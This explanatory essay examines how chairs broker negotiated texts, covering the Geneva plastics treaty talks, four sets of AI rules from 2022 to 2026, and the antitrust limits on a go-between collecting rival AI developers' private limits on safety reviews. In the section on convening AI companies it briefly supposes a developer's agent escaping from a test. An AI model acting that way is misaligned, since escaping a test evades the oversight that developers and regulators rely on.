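A text can annoy both sides without being balanced. Here Vayas had removed the clauses that one camp cared about most without giving the other camp what it needed to sign. In the three-party example, 60 days with limited access would fail for a milder version of the same reason, because it is in the middle but still outside the zone of agreement.

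Many delegates were just as angry about the procedure. Vayas said he had based the draft on discussions two days earlier, but the groups' co-chairs seemed surprised by it. On finance, governments had welcomed a streamlined text as the basis for line-by-line negotiation. One experienced delegate told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin it was "jarring" to see the chair's version replace it. IUCN's *Global Plastics Treaty talks hit setback* (2025) accepted that a chair may propose new text but argued that this text departed from the Assembly's mandate.

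The next day, about 15 countries led by Chile and Japan worked behind closed doors on a package of four issues: production, finance, plastic products and how the treaty's members would make decisions. One delegate called these the first constructive conversations of the meeting. Vayas circulated a revised text at 12:48 a.m. on 15 August. According to Down To Earth's *Consensus fails to unlock global plastic treaty negotiations in Geneva* (2025), the text restored the reference to the full life cycle, recognised chemicals of concern and used "shall" alongside "should" for bans on problematic products. But Japan complained that Vayas had not adequately reflected the small group's results. When parties have balanced four issues against each other, a chair who changes one may undo the whole trade.

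Nigeria said the new text crossed a red line by imposing global caps on production, but e-mc2.gr's *Plastics treaty talks collapse without a deal after “chaotic” negotiations* reports that the text had no dedicated section on production. Delegates had received it in the middle of the night, and some may not have had time to study it.

Norway, Kenya and Senegal were among the governments that saw progress and wanted to build on the revised text. The Arab Group, Bahrain and Indonesia refused to use it as a basis for further talks. Governments then argued about whether they had "rejected" the two texts or merely failed to agree on them, and Vayas confirmed that neither text would appear in the meeting's report. He adjourned the meeting at 9:11 a.m. Four versions of the treaty were in circulation, and governments had not decided which to use next.

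### Would a better chair have succeeded?

A better procedure would have saved some of the work on finance, and if the small group had started earlier, it might have produced a package that everyone had time to study. The rejection on 13 August was partly a reaction to how Vayas had handled the text.

But the dispute over production began before his drafts. Australia told the closing session that countries' red lines were incompatible and left "no pathway for agreement". Colombia blamed a few governments that, in its view, didn't want a treaty at all. If either was right, no wording could have satisfied everyone, and better drafting would only have made that clear sooner. Under the consensus rule, each side could block an agreement, and South Africa called for a way to resolve deadlocks.

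### The plastics talks since Geneva

Vayas resigned in October 2025. Millard (2026) reports in *Chile's climate summit chief to lead plastic pollution treaty talks* that 156 countries met in Geneva on 7 February 2026 to replace him. Kuwait, Iran and Russia wanted more time to find a candidate by consensus, but after hours of fruitless talks the others called a vote. Julio Cordano, a Chilean diplomat, defeated candidates from Senegal and Pakistan.

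One campaigner told Millard that the treaty had "escaped the consensus trap", but that seems premature. Governments had already voted on officers in 2023, and electing a chair by majority doesn't show that they can adopt a treaty that way.

Cordano has been more patient with the text. He calls his draft an "Aid to Negotiations", which implies even less authority than "Chair's Text". He has also tested it in informal meetings of heads of delegation. Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026) describes four days of such talks in September 2026, held to guide his next version. Greenpeace Thailand complained that the talks excluded observers and the press. The day after they ended, CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reported that he was hopeful about the next formal round.

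He had issued the revised version by the beginning of December. According to *A Gut Punch*, a press release from the campaign group Ocean Conservancy, the treaty would not apply to "[levels of] production of [monomers and] plastic polymers in primary forms". If governments kept the bracketed words "levels of", the treaty couldn't limit how much plastic anyone makes but might still deal with how they make it. If they deleted those words, it couldn't regulate production at all. Keeping "monomers and" would extend the exclusion to the chemicals used to make plastic.

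The draft also adds details on a dedicated treaty fund, which many developing countries have asked for, though the fund is still in brackets. Cordano may hope money will persuade some of them to give up limits on production. Ocean Conservancy called the text a disgrace but acknowledged that he had an "unenviable task". SEJ's *New Plastics Treaty Doc ‘Reads Like A Wishlist For US And Saudis’* (2026) quotes similar criticism.

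These are campaigners' reactions, and governments may be more willing to bargain. Their heads of delegation meet again in January 2027, before formal talks in Nairobi in March, so governments will have about three months to study a text instead of an hour. Unless governments first agree on a way to vote, the countries that want limits on production will be able to block the text as easily as the oil producers blocked stronger ones.

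## How four sets of AI rules were negotiated through a chair

Between 2022 and 2026, four groups of negotiators worked from a chair's text to agree on rules for AI. A government with interests of its own chaired the talks in which EU lawmakers amended the AI Act, and 13 independent experts chaired the writing of a code of practice for the companies the Act covers. A Swiss official chaired the Council of Europe's work on a treaty. A Dutch ambassador chaired talks in which the parties to a UN weapons convention looked for common ground on weapons that select their own targets. The amount of evidence about what the parties told the chairs varies widely among the four.

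### The EU amends its AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applications or keeps machinery safe, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties and simplifying other parts of the Act. Cyprus held the Council's rotating Presidency in the first half of 2026, so it had to chair the 27 member governments' talks to find a position they could support, then represent them as a party in negotiations with the European Parliament.

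Cyprus wrote its first compromise text in January, using feedback from the governments, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act*. Delegates received an explanatory note, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2026), before they met on 30 January to discuss the text. They replied with 226 pages of comments and amendments, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. By 6 March, Cyprus was explaining its third version in another note, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). A week later, the governments' ambassadors approved a common position.

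Written comments are an efficient way to consult 27 governments, but governments have reason not to reveal in them how far they would compromise. Agence Europe had seen the 226 pages of comments within days, so a government that wrote down its limit had to assume Parliament would read it too.

The Council, Parliament and the Commission then met in three-way talks known as trilogues. After the first, on 26 March, officials settled most of the text in technical meetings. MLex's *EU governments, lawmakers have agreed on less controversial AI law changes* (2026) lists AI literacy, the use of sensitive data and the registration of certain systems among the points agreed by 20 April. Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus* describes the agreed points as mainly technical details. The second trilogue, on 28 April, ended without a deal on the rest.

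### A menu of concessions

Two days later, Cyprus put two questions to the ambassadors in a note with restricted circulation (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

The first was about new bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Cyprus had already worked out wording with Parliament, and it asked governments whether they "would be flexible to accept the revised wording". The version governments had approved on 22 April covered changes to an existing image only if they made it more explicit. Parliament thought the law's explanatory recitals made this limit clear enough, so Cyprus had removed it from the article and left it in the recitals. A government that disliked the new wording could still accept it without giving up the substance.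 The negotiators had not yet agreed which parts of the body counted as intimate.

The second question was harder. Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product-safety laws in two sections. High-risk AI in products covered by Section A, such as machinery, must meet the Act's requirements directly. For products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of those requirements apply only through the industry's own rules. Parliament wanted to move some or all of the Section A laws to Section B, so that manufacturers would not face two overlapping sets of rules.

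Cyprus reported "near unanimous opposition" among the governments without naming the exceptions. The ambassadors had been at the meeting and presumably knew which governments these were, but Parliament would not have learned this from a leaked copy.

Cyprus had instead offered Parliament a package of six changes at the second trilogue. For example, the Commission could switch off a requirement of the AI Act where another law gave equal protection, and a narrower definition of "safety component" would reduce the number of high-risk products. The note says that Parliament seemed briefly "on the verge of accepting" this "very generous" package, then called it insufficient. Cyprus now asked the governments which of four options they could support:

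| Option | What the governments would offer Parliament |
|---|---|
| **A** | The six-part package as it stood |
| **B** | The package, a deadline of August 2027 for the Commission to decide where requirements overlap, and quality management added to what it could switch off |
| **C** | Option B, with most other duties of developers, importers and distributors added too |
| **D** | Machinery moves from Section A to Section B |

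The choice is between packages like those a chair can offer in a confessional, except that each step from A to C concedes a little more. The governments could adopt a position by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Suppose all 27 could accept A, 22 could accept B, 17 could accept C and six could accept D. If the 17 met the population threshold, Cyprus could offer as much as C.

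But a government that would accept C has a reason to say it can accept only A, because Cyprus might otherwise concede C when B would have been enough. If Parliament found out that most governments could accept C, it would have no reason to settle for less. The ambassadors were also due to answer in front of one another, although any of them could have spoken to Cyprus beforehand. The note shows how a chair can ask for flexibility, but not what the governments answered or whether they answered honestly.

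### The deal on machinery

The third trilogue opened on 6 May and led to a provisional agreement. EU ambassadors approved it on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) and Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026).

The law's title suggests that both sides made concessions. In the note of 30 April, the proposal would have amended two existing regulations. By 22 June, when officials prepared the final vote, the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) listed a third, Regulation 2023/1230, the EU's law on machinery. The governments had probably agreed to special treatment for machinery, the subject of option D. The title doesn't give the terms, so they may not have agreed to move machinery to Section B. Parliament seems to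 have dropped its demand to move the whole list.

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The high-risk duties will now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, and the new bans will apply from 2 December 2026.

Deadlines probably contributed as much to this deal as Cyprus's questions did. Without an agreement, the old duties would have started six days later, which neither side wanted. National leaders had also asked in March for an "ambitious AI Omnibus by July 2026", according to a note on a related proposal (Council of the European Union, 2026). Cyprus had reason to hurry too, because its Presidency ended on 30 June. A chair in that position may press the governments to concede more than they need to, and Cyprus did not sound neutral when it called its own package "very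 generous".

### Independent experts write a code of practice

The AI Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and leaves many details to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must find another way to show the Commission that it complies. So the point at which a developer would refuse to sign depends on how much it fears having to prove compliance on its own.

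The Commission's AI Office convened the negotiations. In September 2024 it appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere signed up to take part.

The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. After each draft, participants could send written comments and attend large online meetings, while developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the experts. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that these workshops gave the largest technology companies privileged access. Other participants had to submit questions through an online tool and vote on which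 ones the experts should answer.

The Commission had announced the workshops at the outset, saying the code was mainly for developers, and had promised to share minutes with all participants. The code's focus on developers explains why they needed a hearing, but not why campaigners didn't get an equally long one. Many developers also felt they weren't getting their way, and in early 2025 executives at Meta and Google publicly attacked the drafts.

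The workshops were unlikely to reveal the most that anyone would accept. A developer would hardly admit in front of its rivals, with someone taking minutes, that it could tolerate a 60-day review. The experts could still learn from the workshops which clauses were unworkable, and the companies may have said more in other, unrecorded conversations.

### What changed between the drafts

In the second draft, developers of the most powerful models had to assess the risk that a model would cause illegal discrimination on a large scale. In the third, the experts moved this to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Rights groups objected, as did several members of Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act. Outsiders could see the change in the public drafts but could not tell what had caused it, because developers could have argued for it in a workshop, in written comments or in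 a private conversation.

Under the final code, developers of the most powerful models should bring in independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched early and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception looks like an answer to the objection that good evaluators are scarce, and it deals with that problem without removing the duty.

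The experts finished the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the developers' duties began. By the start of August, about two dozen companies had signed it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer signed.

The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and xAI signed only the last. Under a consensus rule, either Meta's refusal or xAI's dislike of the other two chapters could have blocked the whole text. Instead, the experts could finish the code without anyone's permission, and each company then decided for itself whether to sign, so the code doesn't cover every company.

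It is hard to tell how much of the result was due to the experts' skill and how much to the law. A developer that refused to sign would still be subject to the AI Act, which the Commission would enforce. Independent chairs of a purely voluntary pact between companies would have no such legal backing.

### The Council of Europe closes the drafting room

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence began work on a treaty in 2022. The EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, also took part. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss government official, chaired the committee and gave it a first draft.

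Campaigners and companies could attend the committee's meetings as observers. But in January 2023 the governments moved the drafting into a smaller group open only to states that might join the treaty. Euractiv, a Brussels news site, reported that the United States had asked for this because it didn't want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders. The observers could still comment on drafts when the full committee met.

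The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted it to. The United States, supported by Britain, Canada and others, wanted the main obligations to apply only to public authorities unless a government chose to extend them to companies. A draft published in December 2023 set out alternative wordings, and the governments agreed on a compromise in March 2024.

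The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each government must also address the risks from other companies' use of AI. When it joins, it must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". For example, the principles apply to a ministry that uses AI to select job candidates, but they apply to a bank using the same system only if the bank's country has declared that they do. National defence is outside the treaty, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

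This kept the United States in the talks, but it let each party keep its own position on the issue they disagreed on most. The declaration makes the compromise a little stronger, because other governments and voters can see what a government has chosen. Campaigners who had asked for equal treatment of public bodies and companies did not get it.

The negotiators probably didn't need to meet in private to find this solution. Both camps' positions had reached the press, and letting each government decide is an obvious answer when some want a rule and others don't. Confidentiality may still have helped governments accept it, since negotiators could discuss a retreat before defending it to campaigners at home. But it also kept those campaigners from challenging the claim that the United States would walk out if the treaty covered companies fully. Schneider may have known how serious that threat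 was, but people outside the negotiations couldn't check.

The convention opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. It will take effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened, none had ratified it. The Council's Treaty Office publishes the current number of ratifications. Signing commits a government to much less than ratifying, and the US government that signed left office four months later.

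### A rolling text on autonomous weapons

The UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts landmines, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draw up elements of a possible agreement by 2026, leaving open whether it would be legally binding.

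Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group. He described his method to governments in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years, and he held many informal consultations in between. In 2024 he combined governments' proposals into a "rolling text", which he kept revising as they reacted to it. He said this had helped move delegates from political positions to legal, military and technical questions.

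*Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists six full or partial versions of the text between November 2024 and September 2025. In den Bosch divided the text into "boxes" that he could revise separately. On the Wednesday of the September 2025 session, for example, he issued a new version of the first box. Delegates discussed it on Thursday and moved on to wording from the International Committee of the Red Cross on Friday (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*).

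By December 2025 the group had provisionally agreed on many passages, but GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that no part has consensus until the whole text does. Such a rule encourages parties to trade concessions, because they can withdraw them if the whole package disappoints. It also lets a party reopen, on the last day, a passage the others thought was settled.

The consultations are harder to follow than the drafts. In den Bosch held an online meeting in January 2026 to explain his latest changes to observers, including campaigners and countries outside the convention. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) describes the meeting. By contrast, *Informal consultations on GGE LAWS* (United Nations, 2026) lists a time and a room in Geneva for a consultation on 18 August, but no papers.

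One delegation asked the chair for a first draft of the final report by the beginning of June so that its ministries could study it before the summer holidays, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. On the morning of the final session, he emailed a revised draft and proposed to start reading it that day, according to another United Nations transcript (2026).

By August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). They included 66 of the convention's 128 parties, but under the consensus rule any one of the other 62 could still block negotiations.

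### The last night in September

In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. So even an honest American answer to In den Bosch in February could have been out of date by September. In the final week, the United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions, although a majority of the countries present supported the draft. The United States also formally asked at least six countries for their support, so some of the bargaining bypassed the chair.

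On the last afternoon, 4 September, In den Bosch read out his understanding of the definition of an autonomous weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. He said the definition depended on what a system could do, regardless of what its designers had intended. He also explained that the phrase "specific group of targets", which could take a system outside the definition, meant a group that the people planning the attack had picked out themselves. A drone sent against one particular column of tanks might therefore fall outside the definition, but a drone sent to find any tanks in a region would not.

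Reading these explanations into the record let him reassure worried delegations without reopening the text. But some readers will see only the text, and a government could later claim it never agreed to the chair's interpretation.

Turkey then said it would join the consensus if the text created no new legal obligations and the word "must" only restated duties that each country already had. It also repeated that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. Turkey asked for its statement to go on the record, and In den Bosch agreed. This let Turkey accept the text, but "must" has much less force for any country that reads it as Turkey does.

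In den Bosch then stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets an overrunning meeting officially finish on time, and told delegates to return at 7:30 p.m. They reached consensus overnight. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* dates the agreement to Saturday 5 September, but In den Bosch later gave the date as Friday 4 September.

The text includes the definition, a requirement for human control and judgement, and measures to reduce risk. The following week, the United States praised the definition and the requirement as important advances. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how people should exercise control, and Switzerland regretted the loss of some central elements. All three countries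 had nevertheless let the text pass.

The countries that wanted strict rules seem to have conceded the most. They also had more to lose if the talks failed, because they had spent three years on the text and needed it as a basis for a treaty. Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, so it could easily accept having no agreement. A chair who wants consensus will find it easier to remove wording that reluctant countries oppose than to persuade them to accept it.

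Deutschlandfunk's *Killer-Roboter* (2026) reports that the text was still unpublished after its adoption. The public could therefore at first judge the last-minute changes only from what those present chose to say about them.

### The November review conference

The September text left open whether an agreement would be binding. That question was left to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Few countries had wanted to chair the conference. Eastern European countries gave up their right to nominate a president, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) described this as unsurprising, since some states had used procedural objections to obstruct earlier meetings. A Swiss ambassador eventually took the post.

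Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating binding rules, with no major military power leading them. More than 100 states called for new law, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, a Romanian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, and the United States was reluctant to accept binding limits.

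Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia had stalled from the first day and had not acted in good faith, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. Private questions are of little use with a party that gains from delay. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president because the negotiations had excluded several countries that are not parties to the convention.

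The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Governments agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years but did not agree to make it binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group of experts can recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that the glass was "half full or half empty".

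The group has made some progress, since it previously had to list elements and must now produce an instrument. But In den Bosch had won consensus in September by leaving out the legal question, and governments postponed that question again in November. If Russia prefers no agreement to any binding one, a chair who needs consensus cannot get a binding text adopted.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere. In October, 163 states backed a call to negotiate in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. Governments have gone outside this convention before, for example when they adopted a separate treaty banning cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States would probably not join a treaty on autonomous weapons made that way, and South Africa and India have warned against splitting the talks between forums. But if the supporters never prepare to leave,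 Russia can keep stalling with little consequence.

### What the chairs had in common

| | AI Act amendment | Code of practice | Council of Europe convention | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chaired** | Cyprus, holding the rotating Presidency | 13 independent experts | A Swiss official | A Dutch ambassador; a Swiss one in November |
| **How they gathered positions** | Written comments, then a menu of options for ambassadors | Written comments, online meetings, workshops for developers | A drafting group closed to observers | Formal sessions and informal consultations |
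| **What they proposed** | Three compromise texts, then a six-part package | Three drafts and a final code | A first draft, revised by the committee | A rolling text |
| **Who moved** | Governments, apparently on machinery; Parliament on the rest of the list | The experts on discrimination; most large Western developers by signing | The EU, on private companies | Mostly states that wanted strict rules |
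| **What resulted** | Binding law, in force since July 2026 | A voluntary code without Meta | A treaty that lets governments choose how to treat companies | A non-binding text and two more years of talks |

In each case, the negotiators spent most of their time criticising a single text, which suggests that the single-text procedure suits AI rules even when the subject is technical and there are many parties. None of the chairs represented the government of the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based. Some chairs were much more neutral than others. Cyprus had a vote on the result and a deadline of its own, while the code's experts answered to no government. The chair with the largest stake in the outcome got the most binding result, which is evidence against the view that neutrality matters above all.

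The decision rules explain more. Cyprus needed only a qualified majority, so it could leave out a few governments. It also had a deadline, since the delay would lapse if the talks continued past 2 August. In den Bosch needed 128 governments to agree, and those that disliked the text lost nothing by waiting. Cyprus also had an easier subject, because it was mostly postponing and loosening existing duties, which parties usually accept more readily than new ones.

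The other three chairs reached agreement partly by leaving the most divisive point open. Developers could choose whether to sign the code and which chapters to accept. Governments could choose how the Council of Europe's treaty would apply to companies, and the weapons text did not specify its legal force. These are sensible ways to save the rest of a deal, but they don't bind the parties that most need to be bound. If each developer could shorten a common safety review as it liked, the review would not protect Birch from Alder.

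### What the secrecy hides

None of these cases shows a chair finding a deal by learning limits that the parties hid from one another. The best evidence is Cyprus's note, which contains only the questions. To see whether the method worked, an outsider would need to know the governments' answers, their real instructions from home, and when Cyprus chose its offer. The outsider could then check whether a government that said "only A" had permission to accept C.

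The same gap makes it hard to interpret the late American and Russian changes in September. The public record doesn't show whether they were real red lines that In den Bosch had known about for months or a bluff timed for when everyone else was tired and afraid of failure. He did well to save so much of the text if the red lines were real, but he gave up more than he had to if they were a bluff.

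It is also unclear whether these compromises depended on secrets. Anyone who had read the press could have suggested that the Council of Europe leave the treatment of companies to each government. The group's mandate already left the legal status of the weapons text open before In den Bosch began drafting. Cyprus's menu comes closest to needing confidential answers, because the right offer depended on how many governments would go beyond A. Even there, a few weeks of open bargaining against the same deadline might have produced much the same result.

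Interviews like those scholars conducted after the climate conferences in Copenhagen and Paris would be useful here too, especially with officials who saw the instructions. Memories fade and people defend their own record, so it would be better to start soon. A chair could also seal her notes for ten years and then open them to researchers, with the parties' consent. A developer that knew this might tell her less, since admitting to weak security could embarrass it long after the talks ended. She could reduce that risk by including in the sealed notes only the answers about bargaining limits, which usually lose their value once there is a deal.

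## Convening rival AI companies

Governments can tell one another almost anything. The United States and China broke no law by holding direct talks on AI in 2026. If the rival companies Alder and Birch held similar talks about when to release their models, their customers could sue them.

Safety information also overlaps with trade secrets. To explain how one of its agents escaped from a test, Alder might have to describe how it trains agents, which Birch would like to know. American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Alder could lose that protection by telling Birch, but probably would not lose it by telling a chair who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

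Companies are also afraid to slow down alone, and here a go-between can collect conditional promises. Suppose five imaginary developers would each adopt a longer safety review if enough of the others did:

| Developer | How many others must join |
|---|---|
| Alder | 1 |
| Birch | 2 |
| Cedar | 2 |
| Dogwood | 3 |
| Elm | Won't join |

If each company waits for the others to commit in public, none will commit. A go-between who has all five answers can see that Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood could commit together, since each would have three others with it. Unfortunately, an agreement of this kind is the most likely to break competition law.

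### What competition law forbids

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts condemn some agreements outright, including price-fixing and pure limits on output, but judge most other collaborations by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint promise to slow down could count as a limit on output, in which case good intentions would not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected public safety.

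A common 60-day review has a safety purpose, but it also stops each company from releasing a model sooner than its rivals. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats discussions of release timing as much closer to an antitrust violation than reports of technical vulnerabilities. A chair should therefore get legal advice before asking either company how many days it could accept.

Inviting a government official would not make the talks lawful. In a 1940 Supreme Court case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Court held that the officials' knowledge gave the companies no immunity, because the companies had not used the approval procedure Congress had set.

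Antitrust law gives rivals more freedom to lobby together than to make agreements among themselves. The Supreme Court has generally protected companies that jointly ask for a law, even one that would reduce competition. A chair could help ten developers write a testing rule for Congress to enact, although they would risk antitrust liability if they agreed to follow it before Congress acted.

### Returning totals instead of answers

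In the 1990s the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told hospitals and doctors how they could compare prices and wages without much fear of prosecution. Other industries came to rely on the same advice. A survey fell within this "safety zone" if it met four conditions:

- a third party ran it;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five organisations contributed to each published figure, and none accounted for more than 25% of it;
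- nobody could work out an individual organisation's answer.

The minimum of five matters because each contributor to an average can subtract its own answer. If Alder and Birch are the only contributors, each learns the other's figure exactly. With five contributors, each learns only the total for the other four.

Comparing totals over time can still reveal one developer's figure. Suppose five developers report 40 serious incidents between them in one quarter, and a sixth joins in the next quarter, when the total is 65. Everyone will guess that the newcomer had about 25. The go-between could wait to publish a new total until several developers have joined, or publish only a range.

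The chair can also ask each company in private whether it would accept a 60-day review if all the others did, and then announce only "yes" if they all agree or "no" if they don't. A "no" doesn't show who refused when there are ten companies, but when there are only two, a company that said yes will know that the other refused. Repeated questions reveal more. If the longest review that every company would accept is between 0 and 100 days, seven well-chosen questions are enough to find it to the exact day. The chair should therefore fix the number of questions in advance.

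The Justice Department withdrew the safety zone in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July. Officials thought it too permissive, partly because companies could now use software to learn a lot about competitors from old or combined data. Companies lost the assurance that the agencies wouldn't challenge such surveys, though the withdrawal didn't make the surveys illegal.

### When the go-between helps to form a cartel

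Competitors can conspire through a third party without speaking to each other. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino-hotels of fixing room rates through shared pricing software. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the casinos allegedly gave the software current, private data, knew that their competitors did the same, and largely followed its recommendations.

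A chair who collects private limits from several developers and proposes one number that they all adopt would be doing something uncomfortably similar. The comparison isn't exact, because the casinos' case is about prices and the court decided only that it could proceed. Another appeals court had dismissed a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels in 2025. But Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) finds that both rulings depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information, and a chair who consults developers in confidence pools such information too. It adds that European regulators can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement.

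The safest questions for a chair to ask are about past facts and technical dangers, such as how long a company's last safety tests took or which attacks defeated them. Asking "Would you delay your next model by 60 days?" is much riskier, even if the chair reports only a yes or no, because a unanimous yes looks very much like an agreement.

### Guidance and exemptions in 2026

The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

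In a 2014 statement that remains useful, the agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Developers could rely on similar reasoning to warn each other that a certain trick defeats their safeguards, but not to discuss when to release a model. They can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, said in September that any leading AI company with a concern "would get a meeting". A chair could apply for a letter before her first consultation and attach the questions she plans to ask.

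AI companies disagree about whether they need more than this. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company's existing safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver. Koenig's (2026) *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

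Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a more limited bill that would let companies share information about loss of control over AI, about cyber and biological threats, and about Chinese attempts to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays a report that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. As described, the proposal would protect companies when they share warnings about a dangerous model, but not when they promise to delay one.

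Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance instead. Guidance from the agencies would have limited value, because it doesn't stop states or private citizens from suing.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. It isn't clear who wrote the text.

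The signatories' comments show that they didn't have to agree on much to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants companies and countries to coordinate to slow the race. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like companies to start designing the tools before the government gets involved.

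People who disagree about whether to slow down could all ask for the ability to do it, so a chair might start with that modest request. But the statement contains no requests of the companies themselves, so it is poor evidence of what any of them would accept.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common limits. For example, a model that could break into computer systems at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety checks before the company developed it further. Finally, democratic and authoritarian governments would agree on limits that inspectors could verify.

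Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately, since that step needs no agreement with rivals. Amodei wrote that the companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination, perhaps through "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". He was therefore open to a mediator, though he had a government in mind.

Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise about evaluators. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay, and that Musk suggested companies test one another's models before release. Such testing would give each company an early look at its rivals' products. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that companies already had strong reasons to move at a safe pace.

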